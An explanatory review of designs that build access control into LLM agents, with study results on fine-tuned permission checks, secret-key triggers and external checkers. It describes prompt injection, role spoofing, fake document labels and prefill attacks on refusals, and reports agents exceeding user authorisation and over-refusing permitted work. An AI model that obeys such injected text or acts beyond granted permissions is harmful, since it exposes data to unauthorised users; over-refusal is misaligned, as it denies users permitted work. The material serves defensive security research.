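# Building access control into an AI agent's model through fine-tuning or dedicated neurons

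## What does it mean to build access control into a model?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides which user may see which information or perform which action. It became necessary once several people shared one machine, and it has usually been a program between the user and the data. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as databases, mail or code execution. Agents complicate access control because a company may run a single agent for everyone, with access to files that many of its users aren't allowed to open. Developers can put the check in an external module, a program or second model outside the agent's main model that allows or blocks requests, answers and tool calls. Or they can try built-in control, which puts the rule in the main model's own weights, internal states or parts.

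The position paper *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) describes a hypothetical company agent that can open a sensitive quarterly financial report. Alice, a senior manager, asks for a summary of the third quarter for the board meeting. The system confirms her clearance, and she gets a detailed summary with specific figures and client information. Bob, a junior analyst, makes the same request. His purpose is legitimate, but his role does not require all of the data, so the agent gives him an overview that leaves out the sensitive figures, masks the names of confidential clients and reduces the company's strategy to general remarks about new markets.

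Alice and Bob ask for the same thing in the same words, so what each may have must depend on who is asking. That information must come from trusted metadata, which is information about the user that the login system supplies and the text of a prompt cannot change. Otherwise, Bob could bypass the access control and get Alice's version by writing that he is a senior manager.

### Roles, privileges and the confused deputy

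Access control enforces a policy, which is a set of written rules. A policy that lists each person's access to each file soon becomes unmanageable, and the usual solution is role-based access control. In *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn explain that administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to those roles, and that users have no discretion over access. The formal model dates from 1992, according to NIST, the US standards institute. In the example, the senior manager's role would carry permission to see the whole report, and the junior analyst's role would carry permission to see an overview. When Bob is promoted, an administrator changes his role without changing the rules.

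The standard principle for deciding how much a role should allow is least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", to limit the damage from an accident or error. This is harder to apply to agents because they choose how to reach a goal. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that can either process approved records locally or send a broader dataset to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan even though the task doesn't require it.

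Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object. They warned designers to be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because every remembered result has to be updated when someone's authority changes. Training a policy into a model's weights is a form of remembering. If the training examples show junior analysts being refused the client list, and the company opens the list to them a month later, the weights still encode the old rule. The warning matters less for a model that has learned to apply whatever policy text it is given.

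The classic failure of access control is the confused deputy, a highly privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. Unlike ordinary users, the compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

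An agent that can open the financial report is in the compiler's position. Bob cannot open the file himself, but he can give instructions to an agent that can. Anyone else whose text reaches an agent can try to instruct it too. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that a database engine can keep instructions apart from data, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He doubts this can be fully fixed and recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do, which is an argument against leaving access control to the model.

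### Where a rule could sit inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. The list for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The units of the feed-forward part are called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and the result determines what the neuron adds to that state. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model does these calculations. Training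 sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them.

The largest model in Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had about 52 billion weights, 64 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Its feed-forward parts were four times as wide, with 32,768 neurons per layer, or about two million in all. "Dedicated neurons" for access control would be a small group of neurons like these.

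Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. For access control, an example might consist of a role, a request and the right response, and each training step shifts the weights slightly to make that response more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the model's weights and trains only small added matrices. For a d × d weight matrix W, LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, and the model then computes with W + BA. With d = 8,192 and r = 8, the added matrices hold 131,072 numbers, 1/512 of the roughly 67 million in W. Because the addition is separate from W, an engineer can load it for some users and leave it out for others.

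"Building it in" therefore covers several different designs. A developer can fine-tune the weights until the model gives Bob the more limited answer. Other designs read or alter the hidden states while the model runs, tie the rule to particular neurons, or keep an ability in a part of the model that stays switched off for users without permission. The designs also differ in how they receive the user's role. If the developer writes the role into the prompt, the model processes it as tokens like any others, and must have learned to give those tokens more weight than Bob's own claims about himself. A switch that the login system sets directly does not depend on the model having learned this.

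### The framework and its claim

Li and colleagues want access control to do more than allow or deny requests. Their framework has two modules. The first evaluates the context of a request, starting with the user's identity and relationship to the agent, including trust built up over time. It also considers the setting, such as a formal meeting or a private conversation, and the purpose, which may be an honest wish for a summary or an attempt to extract raw data. Finally, it takes into account the legal, ethical and cultural norms that apply. The second module shapes the answer and can reduce detail, mask names and numbers, or paraphrase.

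Shaped answers are older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder described a user who is allowed to see the average of the values in a file but no single value, and they warned that people can work out protected data from permitted statistics. If the agent gives Bob total revenue both with and without the largest client, he can subtract to find that client's revenue, which neither answer contained.

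The context module raises a different difficulty because Li and colleagues evaluate role, trust, history and apparent purpose together, without separating information that helps with a decision from a source that has the authority to make it. Zhou and Zhang do make that distinction. For example, a trusted directory can establish which address belongs to an approved recipient, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in somebody else has no authority to add that person. The safe way to run Li and colleagues' framework would be to let the login system set the most that Bob may see, and to let judgments about context reduce that access but never increase it.

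Li and colleagues describe a reasoning engine that carries out the evaluation and shapes the answer, and they give two ways to implement it. One is an independent module that intercepts requests and responses before the agent processes or sends them. This design is modular and easy to audit, but it may add delay, and it has trouble capturing all the context that the main model holds. The other is to build the control into the model through fine-tuning or dedicated neurons, which they call "deep integration". They conclude that "only deep integration" can give an agent both the short delay and the "high-fidelity reasoning" that it needs to deal with people in real time.

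Much of the field controls access by other means. Zhou and Zhang's survey of work from 2024 to 2026 sorts the mechanisms into four families: specifying policies, managing identity and delegation, checking actions and resources, and controlling the flow of information. None of the four consists of training the policy into the main model.

### How well the argument holds

Li and colleagues report no experiment, so the claim depends on their reasoning alone. They are right that an external check adds time, but how much depends on the check. Looking up a role in a table is much faster than consulting a second large language model, though both are external. Built-in control can also add time if the model has to write out its reasoning about the rule before it answers. Li and colleagues give no figure for the delay that real-time use can tolerate, so it is hard to see what supports the word "only".

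The claim about fidelity rests on the model having context that an external module may lack, such as the earlier conversation or the documents that the agent has retrieved. Developers can pass that text to the module, though doing so adds some delay. The model's hidden states are harder to pass on, and experiments would have to show whether they contain anything that the text does not. More context also brings risk, because hostile instructions arrive through it. A checker that receives only Bob's role, the name of the file and the requested operation can't consider why Bob wants the report, but instructions injected into a document can't reach it either.

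A more serious problem is that the position paper's recommendation may conflict with its own case for a dedicated engine. Li and colleagues appeal to the separation of concerns, arguing that the engine should operate independently because the main model is open to prompt injection and similar manipulation. Making the main model responsible for its own security, they argue, would distract it from its task and leave it highly susceptible to attack. A few paragraphs later, they recommend fine-tuning the check into the agent's own architecture. If that means the main model's weights, they would be giving responsibility for security to a model they consider too easy to manipulate.

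One possible solution is the engine design they favour, a compact "neuro-symbolic reasoner". The neural part interprets language and social context. The symbolic part, which could use formal logic or a graph of known facts, applies the rules deterministically and in a form that people can inspect. For example, a rule might release full figures if the user is a senior manager and the purpose is board business. The neural part would judge the purpose from the conversation, and the symbolic part would combine that judgment with the user's role to return a decision.

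This deals with part of the problem, since a prompt cannot change a logical rule, however persuasive it is. But the rule can still produce the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. If the neural part also infers the role, and infers it from Bob's message, the system will release the figures to Bob even if the logic is flawless. So the role has to come from trusted metadata. The reasoner's location also matters. A compact reasoner next to the main model is an external module with a learned front end, so the objections about delay and missing context apply to it too. Those objections don't apply to a reasoner inside the main model, but it loses much of its insulation. Li and colleagues ask for "a degree of insulation" and do not say how much. A part of the model that ordinary prompts cannot switch on or off might qualify, though they describe no such mechanism.

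### What the cited study supports

Li and colleagues cite only one source for fine-tuning and dedicated neurons, a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues on making a general assistant helpful, honest and harmless. The study examines prompting, a technique called context distillation, and preference models. It contains no access-control experiment and does not deal with dedicated neurons.

Context distillation is the relevant part. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, with fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. A prompt like this takes up room in the context and costs computation whenever the model runs. To avoid that, they fine-tuned the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, using the loss

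$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for X with the prompt in front, and p_θ gives the new model's probabilities without it. Training reduces D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first.

For access control, the conversations could be replaced with a company's policy, which might produce a model that follows the policy without processing it again at every request. The study gives this idea some support, since distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. Human raters comparing answers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers took as weak evidence of a small loss. Another drawback, as Askell and colleagues point out, is that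 people cannot read the distilled version of a prompt the way they can read the prompt itself.

Askell and colleagues distilled one fixed way of behaving, the same for every user. That is far from access control for Alice and Bob, which needs behaviour that depends on the user's role and does not change when the user lies about it. They tested neither property. A small side experiment also shows that training on a text differs from having it in the context. With the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. After fine-tuning on the same list, it picks up the counting pattern but does not start from 64. By analogy, a model fine-tuned on the text of a policy may become good at producing policy documents but still show Bob the client list.

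Other parts of the study fit an external module better. Askell and colleagues mention that preference models, which score responses, can serve as filters, and they add in an appendix that "not all security features will be features of the AI system itself". On yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, training a model to tell good samples from bad did about as well as training it to imitate good ones. A permit-or-deny decision seems similar, so the result gives little reason to expect either design to be more accurate, although code tests are very different from company policy. The study shows that fine-tuning can move the effect of an instruction into the weights, but it doesn't support the claim that only deep integration is fast and faithful enough.

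### What the experiments have to measure

Latency is the delay that a check adds to an answer or action. It includes the time for everything the design adds, such as a call to a second model, extra reasoning tokens or loading a LoRA matrix. This delay should be compared with the time the agent would take without the check. Because the claim contains the word "only", a single external module that is fast and accurate enough would refute it.

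Fidelity is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues never define it. Experiments can measure it as how often the system's decisions match the policy, given everything relevant in the context. The overall rate can mislead, though. If 20 of 1,000 requests are forbidden, a system that allows everything matches the policy 98% of the time but blocks none of the forbidden requests. Experiments therefore need to count false permits, where the system allows a request that the policy forbids, separately from over-refusals, where it refuses a request that the policy allows. Zhou and Zhang's security requirement is that the effects the controls allow must be a subset of those the policy allows. One false permit violates this requirement, whereas an over-refusal does not violate it but prevents useful work. Redacted answers can be scored the same way, so a client's name left in Bob's overview counts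 as a false permit. The experiments have to establish whether built-in control makes fewer of these errors than an external module with the same policy and context.

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish which rule the system applied and whether it always applied it. Li and colleagues concede that the external module is easier to audit. According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check the set relation mechanically if the policy and each tool's effects have a simple enough formal description and no action can bypass the controls. Model weights come with no such description, so an auditor mostly has to test behaviour one request at a time. How much assurance can such tests give, and how much speed or accuracy would a company have to gain before it accepted less assurance?

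## Can fine-tuning teach a model to check permissions before it acts?

A developer can try to build in access control without training by writing the user's permissions into the prompt and relying on the model to respect them. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten frontier models in April and May 2026, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair contain the same request but differ in one fact supplied by the system, such as the user's list of permissions, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. With the permission list and the source of each document in the prompt, the models refused 86% of forbidden requests but completed only about 63% of permitted ones. They handled both scenarios correctly in 49% of pairs. In 22% of 500 audited failures on permitted requests, the model refused because the material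 looked sensitive, without mentioning permissions.

Letting the model think for longer doesn't seem to help it stay within its permissions. In the 6,864 agent runs reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorised 19.2% of the time, and the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Fine-tuning might do better if it teaches the model to always reason specifically about permissions before doing anything else.

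### How Chain-of-Authorization works

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, fine-tune a model to write out a permission check before each answer or tool call. (They are a different group from the Li, Huang and colleagues of the position paper.) Their scheme relies on permission labels, which are short tags such as "biology" or "write". Each user holds a set of labels, C_u. A request can need labels for the knowledge it draws on, for the documents that the agent has retrieved, and for the tool it would call. If C_req is the set of all the labels needed, the policy function is

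$$\phi(C_{req}, C_u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_{req} \subseteq C_u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the model should behave like this:

$$\pi_\theta(Y \mid Q, E, G, C) = \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(Y \mid Q, E, G) & \text{if } \phi = 1 \\ \delta_{rej}(Y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Q is the user's request, E the retrieved text, G the available tools, C the labels and Y the output. The term π_θ is the output distribution of a model with weights θ, and δ_rej is a distribution that puts all its probability on refusals. So a user who holds every required label gets the normal response, and anyone else gets a refusal.

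This access control is narrower than what the position paper proposed. Bob was supposed to get an overview of the quarterly report, but under this rule he gets either the full answer or nothing, and the model refuses if even one of the retrieved documents is forbidden to him.

Plain labels can also grant unintended permissions when some name things and others name actions. An employee who may read client records and send mail needs the labels "records", "mail", "read" and "write", which also let her change client records. Combined labels such as "records:write", the form Siu and colleagues use in their permission lists, avoid this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues keep the two kinds of label separate in their tool-calling experiment.

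At run time, software around the model puts the user's labels and the tools' labels into the system prompt, the part of the input that the developer controls. It also attaches a label to each retrieved document. The model then writes the check T in three stages: what the request needs, what the user holds, and the decision. Only after that does it write the answer or tool call Y. If X is the whole input, labels included, the probability of the output factorises as

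$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X)\cdot \pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)$$

The equation holds for any model that writes T before Y, so it provides no security by itself. It does show that a model can produce a false permit either by writing a wrong check or by writing a correct check and then ignoring it.

The training loss is the usual one for fine-tuning a language model:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(X,T,Y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = -\sum_{(X,T,Y)\in D} \big[\log \pi_\theta(T \mid X) + \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)\big]$$

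The first term in the brackets rewards the right check and the second rewards the right response to it. Neither term penalizes a false permit more than an over-refusal, although most companies would consider a false permit worse.

What the model learns therefore depends on the examples in D. Li, Liu and colleagues make them from existing datasets of questions or commands, by varying the labels that the user holds:

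- In a matched example, the user holds the required labels. The check ends in a match and the normal response follows.
- In a mismatched example, the user holds some labels, but the required labels are not a subset of them. The check ends in a mismatch and a refusal follows.
- In a public example, the user holds only a special "public" label, and a refusal follows.

In the matched examples, Li, Liu and colleagues give the user exactly the labels that the task requires. A model could fit these examples by learning to answer only when the user's labels and the required labels are identical, which is stricter than the subset rule. Such a model might refuse Alice, the senior manager, because she would hold many more labels than any single request needs. They report no separate test of users like her.

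### A user who may read but not write

The tool-calling experiment uses Mobile-Actions, a Google dataset of commands for a phone assistant. Each tool has one label for the type of object (system, information or communication) and one for the operation (read or write). Suppose that Bob may read information but not change it, and that he asks the agent to put a client's new telephone number into the address book. Filled in for this request, the template looks roughly like this:

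| Stage | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| What the request needs | User wants to update a contact. Target tool: update_contact. Tool permissions: object type, information; operation, write. |
| What the user holds | User permissions: object type, information; operation, read. |
| Comparison | Object type: user has information, tool needs information, match. Operation: user has read, tool needs write, mismatch. |
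| Decision | Final decision: mismatch. |

The model then writes a refusal. The policy function gives φ = 0 because {information, write} is not a subset of {information, read}. If Bob had asked for the client's current number, the tool would have needed "information" and "read", so the check would have ended in a match and the model would have written the tool call.

In this design, only the model's output keeps Bob from changing the address book. If the model mistakenly writes "match" and then writes the tool call, the tool will run with the agent's authority, just as the Tymshare compiler used its own authority to write to the billing file.

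### Accuracy and refusals

Li, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using LoRA with r = 64 and three passes through the training data. Of their five datasets, WMDP and MMLU test knowledge in the model's weights. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU covers 57 academic subjects. SQuAD and Covid-QA contain questions about retrieved documents, with the document titles as labels. Mobile-Actions covers tool calls. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the user holds the right labels, with the models in the order Qwen, Llama, Mistral.

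| Dataset | Labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain-of-Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3 | 61.8 / 68.2 / 67.5 | 59.6 / 67.8 / 69.0 |
| MMLU | 57 | 59.5 / 69.5 / 67.3 | 56.4 / 62.9 / 57.0 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 86.6 / 89.5 / 89.7 | 84.7 / 86.1 / 83.2 |
| Covid-QA | 1,234 | 63.2 / 67.6 / 66.0 | 60.9 / 62.1 / 57.9 |
| Mobile-Actions | 5 | 95.2 / 95.3 / 95.8 | 94.5 / 95.0 / 96.1 |

The check barely affects performance on tool calls. Chain-of-Authorization scores between 94.5 and 96.1%, compared with 95.2 to 95.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Mistral loses more on other tasks: about ten points on MMLU, eight on Covid-QA and more than six on SQuAD. Li, Liu and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing performance as nearly identical across tasks. A plausible cause of the MMLU loss is that the model must first identify which of 57 subjects a question belongs to. If it mistakes a chemistry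 question for a physics question, it will refuse a user who holds the chemistry label.

When the user lacked the required labels, the models refused nearly 100% of requests on all five datasets, for both mismatched and public users. The ordinary fine-tuned models hardly ever refused. A response counted as a refusal if it contained the word "Sorry", even if it then gave the answer. That probably didn't happen much, because accuracy on forbidden requests fell to around zero.

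They then tried to overcome the models' refusals with hand-written prompts, persuasive rewrites by another language model, and an automatic search that revises a prompt based on the target model's answers. For users with the wrong labels, these attempts succeeded on at most two of the 732 WMDP test questions (0.27%) for any of the three models. The two larger models resisted equally well with public users.

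The smallest model had not learned to refuse public users reliably, though this should be the easiest of the three cases because there are no labels to compare. It failed to refuse between 4.5 and 9.1% of the hand-written and persuasive prompts from these users. It also failed to refuse 6.5% of their plain questions, so persuasion explains little of these failures. Strangely, the automatic search was the least successful attack on this model, at 0.7%.

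Even if a model makes no mistakes on 732 forbidden questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence), or about four false permits per thousand forbidden requests. The adversarial prompts also covered only WMDP, where a user asks a multiple-choice question and there are no tools or retrieved documents, so they don't test prompt injection through material the agent reads.

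### Does the written check decide the answer?

A model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what it does next, so Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether the written permission check affects whether the model refuses. They gave permitted requests to the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on WMDP, then inserted a contradiction at one of four points: the user's permissions in the system prompt, the statement of what the request needs, the statement of what the user holds, or the decision. Each edit raised the refusal rate from 0 to 100%.

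This is good evidence that the model uses what it has written. The edit to the system prompt adds little, since a model should decide differently when it sees different permissions. The result is weaker evidence that the model reasons from the labels to a decision and then follows that decision. Every edit hints at a mismatch, so a model that refused at any such hint would produce the same result.

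It would be more informative to make the opposite edit, writing "match" in the decision for a forbidden request, and see whether the model answers. Li, Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their training data suggest that the model would answer, since every check that ends in a match comes before a normal response, and no example shows what to do when the decision contradicts the labels above it. If the model did answer, the check would control the outcome, but anyone who could insert a false "match" could control it too. If the model still refused, it would be harder to fool, but the refusal would depend on something other than the written decision, which would make the check less useful as an audit record.

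The study also lacks a comparison that would show what the check contributes. Li, Liu and colleagues could have trained a model on the same matched, mismatched and public examples with the check removed, or prompted a model that hadn't been fine-tuned to fill in the template. In their plots of the hidden states, permitted and forbidden requests separate only after the model has written the check, which suggests that the check matters. Still, some of the benefit may come from the refusal examples alone, or from a skill the models already had.

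A related experiment lends some support to the second possibility. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to translate written requirements into Cedar, a formal language for access policies. It beat the much larger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, neither of which had this training, by 13 and 16 percentage points. Models without this training rarely wrote valid Cedar, but when they did, their logic was often correct. The researchers conclude that the first stage of training worked largely by letting models express authorization logic they already had. Comparing two short lists of labels is easier than writing a policy, so Chain-of-Authorization may mainly teach a model to make the comparison every time.

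### Labels that are always familiar and always right

The same types of label appear in training and testing. Li, Liu and colleagues add each label to the model's vocabulary as a new token, so the tokenizer can't split it. Much of the check then consists of seeing whether the same token appears in two places. Covid-QA suggests that the models learned to make this comparison in general, since its 1,252 training examples are too few to memorise how to treat each of its 1,234 labels separately.

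Moving Bob from one existing label to another only requires a change to the system prompt. But if the company creates a label for a new department after training, the label's token would be new to the model. No experiment shows what the model would do with such a token, so adding a department might require more training.

In these tests, the labels on users, documents and tools are also always correct. In a company, somebody has to label every file and tool, and some of the labels will be wrong. If an administrator marks a tool that deletes files as "read", even a perfect check will let Bob use it. An outsider who writes part of a document could also include a fake label, which would sit near the real one in the model's context. Siu and colleagues tried something similar by placing false source labels and false permissions in documents. Their models, which had not been trained to check permissions,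 followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Most of the models never did, and a few did often. Nobody has run that test on a model trained with Chain-of-Authorization.

The check itself can also reveal information. In the SQuAD and Covid-QA experiments, it includes the labels of the retrieved documents, which are their titles. If the agent shows Bob the check along with the refusal, he learns that the documents exist and what they are called.

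### Secret keys and hidden signals

Earlier researchers also trained permissions into models, but without a written check. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents the user's authority as a secret key of ten random tokens. Authorised users' system prompts contain this key, which acts as a benign backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour). The model should answer questions about restricted knowledge if the key is present and refuse them otherwise.

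The training method is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses where one is better than the other. For a restricted question x asked with the key λ, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{ref}(y \mid \lambda, x)$$

Here y_w is the detailed answer, y_l is the refusal, and r(y) measures how much more probable a response y has become during training. The probabilities f_θ come from the model in training, and f_ref from the model before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from the earlier model. Training makes the detailed answer more likely relative to the refusal. When the key is missing, the refusal becomes y_w and the detailed answer becomes y_l.

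Liu and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On medical questions, the models answered fewer than 1% of the forbidden requests. A finer-grained test restricted knowledge about a tenth of the invented authors in a dataset of fictional biographies. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 97 to 99% in this test, but answering forbidden requests barely lowers them because the models were supposed to answer ten out of every eleven requests. The published precision and recall imply that the three models answered about 17%, 1% and 11% of the forbidden requests.

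The models rejected every random key the researchers tried. Theft is a more realistic danger than guessing, because everyone with access uses the same fixed key and replacing it requires retraining the model. There are also only two levels of access, with the key and without it.

*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording of a query to indicate which group the user belongs to, so users don't need a key. The researchers divide the less common words into two halves, one for trusted experts and one for everybody else. Once the login system has identified the user, a small language model rewrites the query before it reaches the main model, keeping the meaning nearly the same. During the rewrite, the system subtracts 10 from the score of each token in the other group's half, which cuts that token's odds by a factor of about 22,000. Fine-tuning then trains the main model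 to answer medical and legal questions in the experts' wording and refuse those in the other group's.

GPT-4o trained in this way refused all forbidden questions from MedQA, a medical dataset not seen in training. After fine-tuning on the original wording, it refused 1% of them. The drawback was that on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the model answered only 85% of the experts' permitted questions. Saha and colleagues say that their method "fails closed", meaning that the model refuses when in doubt. This is true of GPT-4o but not of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which answered 36% of the forbidden MedQA questions.

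The security argument is that Bob gains nothing by imitating an expert's vocabulary, because the system will rewrite his query anyway. He would have to get around the login system or reach the main model directly. The researchers also tested an attack that supplies the opening words of an answer for the model to continue. It worked on GPT-4o less than 1% of the time, compared with 12 to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning. On GPT-4.1-mini it still worked 23 to 44% of the time. Saha and colleagues claimed resistance to prompt-based attacks in general in their May preprint, but only to this kind of attack in the version published in November 2025.

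### When the weights have to remember the policy

Both of these methods recognise two kinds of user. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tests twenty roles, from chief executive to team member. Each request is preceded by the user's role but has no label for the role it requires, so the model has to learn from about 6,000 training examples which roles may make which requests. The policy is therefore in the weights, whereas Chain-of-Authorization puts most of the facts in the prompt and trains the model to compare them.

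Almheiri and colleagues trained six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer or refuse directly. The models allowed 24 to 34% of the forbidden requests in a dataset adapted from existing instructions, and 30 to 50% in a dataset of invented office requests. They refused 17 to 23% of the permitted requests in the first dataset and 5 to 15% in the second. The models usually rejected requests from roles outside the company, but they rejected only 50 to 76% of requests from real employees for somebody else's material and 40 to 67% of requests with malformed role names.

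When the researchers trained the same models to output only "True" or "False", the models made far fewer over-refusals and, in most cases, fewer false permits. This fits the idea behind Chain-of-Authorization, that a model should decide whether a request is permitted before it starts to answer. The two studies use different data, so their error rates aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that models can compare labels they are given much more easily than they can recall an organisation's rules. Almheiri and colleagues did not study what happens when a company adds or changes roles after training.

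### Training without a decision

In the last of the earlier approaches, ordinary software controls access instead of the model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) divides a company's data into domains, each containing records that require the same credentials, and trains a separate LoRA addition on each domain. When a user logs in, the software looks up the user's domains and loads the matching additions. If Bob has no access to the client domain, the addition trained on it is not used to compute his answer, whatever he writes in the prompt.

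This is a much stronger guarantee than a high refusal rate, provided the login system is sound and the software loads the right matrices. It covers only what the model learned from the domains during fine-tuning. Everything in the original model remains available to everyone, and the separation does not restrict tool calls or documents in the prompt.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested their implementation on two models and five datasets. For users with one domain, an auditor with samples of the training data could usually tell almost perfectly which addition was active. Users with several domains are harder to serve. Averaging the effects of several additions ruined performance beyond two domains. Merging the matrices worked somewhat better, but performance still fell as the number of domains grew. Training a new addition for each combination of domains worked best, but covering every combination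 of ten domains would take 1,023 additions. A real company would need far fewer, though probably still a lot.

Li, Liu and colleagues used versions of SudoLM and Permissioned LLMs as baselines and found both far worse at refusing than Chain-of-Authorization. These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Permissioned LLMs is designed to answer without the forbidden knowledge, not to refuse, and in this test public users got the original model. SudoLM was built for a single key, but the researchers gave it many labels to tell apart. They also trained it with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁶. In a separate experiment, Chain-of-Authorization itself failed to learn the difference between permitted and forbidden requests even at twice that rate. Preference training often needs smaller steps, and the researchers say they searched for the best rate for each method,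 so the choice may have been reasonable. But with Llama, their version of SudoLM scored 14% on MMLU even for users who had permission, compared with 62% for the untrained model, so it can't show how well the original method works.

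## Does a fine-tuned model follow the policy more accurately than a separate checker?

Testing the position paper's claim about fidelity requires giving a fine-tuned model and a separate checker the same requests and policy. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) did this with database questions in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. A user asks in plain English for, say, the average salary in each department. The system must translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or refuse if the user's role doesn't allow access to salaries.

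### Three designs and four roles

Klisura and colleagues started with Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions with correct SQL queries. BIRD's databases are larger and more like those of real companies. The researchers created four roles for each database. Role 1 can read everything, role 2 only some of the tables, role 3 every table but only selected columns, and role 4 little more than a few non-sensitive tables. A program then labelled each request as permitted or forbidden for each role by comparing the tables and columns in the correct query with the role's permissions.

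They compared three designs:

- A single prompted model receives the question, the structure of the database and the policy, and writes either a query or a refusal.
- In the paired design, a generator turns the question into SQL without knowing the policy. A second model, the checker, receives the SQL, the user's identity and the policy. It lists the tables and columns that the query uses and then allows or blocks it.
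- A fine-tuned model receives the same input as the prompted one, after LoRA training on Spider questions (r = 16, three passes through the data). Its training examples contain only the final query or refusal, with no written check like the one in Chain-of-Authorization.

The fine-tuned model reads the policy in its prompt, so it only has to apply the rules, not remember them.

### A lead that reverses on new databases

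The main scores are precision, recall and F1 for refusals. Let r be the number of forbidden requests that the system refuses, o the number of over-refusals and f the number of false permits. Then

$$P = \frac{r}{r+o}, \qquad R = \frac{r}{r+f}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows precision (P), recall (R) and F1 for two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Precision falls when the system refuses permitted requests, and recall falls when it allows forbidden ones. F1 is high only if both are high. The prompted and paired systems had no worked examples in their prompts.

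| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.642 / 0.561 / 0.599 | 0.502 / 0.613 / 0.552 |
| Mistral with a checker | 0.909 / 0.842 / 0.874 | 0.769 / 0.869 / 0.816 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.936 / 0.929 / 0.933 | 0.562 / 0.807 / 0.663 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.935 / 0.577 / 0.713 | 0.511 / 0.830 / 0.633 |
| Llama with a checker | 0.866 / 0.876 / 0.871 | 0.766 / 0.927 / 0.839 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.839 / 0.922 / 0.878 | 0.566 / 0.754 / 0.646 |

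On Spider, fine-tuned Mistral is clearly more accurate than Mistral with a checker, while the two Llama systems are almost equal. On BIRD, which was not used in training, the checker is much more accurate for both models. Even the Spider result is weak evidence about accuracy on new databases. The test used new questions and new combinations of database and role, but the training data could have included the same databases under other roles.

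If the policy forbade half of 1,000 BIRD requests, fine-tuned Mistral would make about 96 false permits and 314 over-refusals at the published rates. Mistral with a checker would make about 65 false permits and 130 over-refusals. A system that refused every request would score an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.663. With the same split on Spider, the fine-tuned model would make about 35 false permits and 32 over-refusals, while Mistral with a checker would make about 79 and 42.

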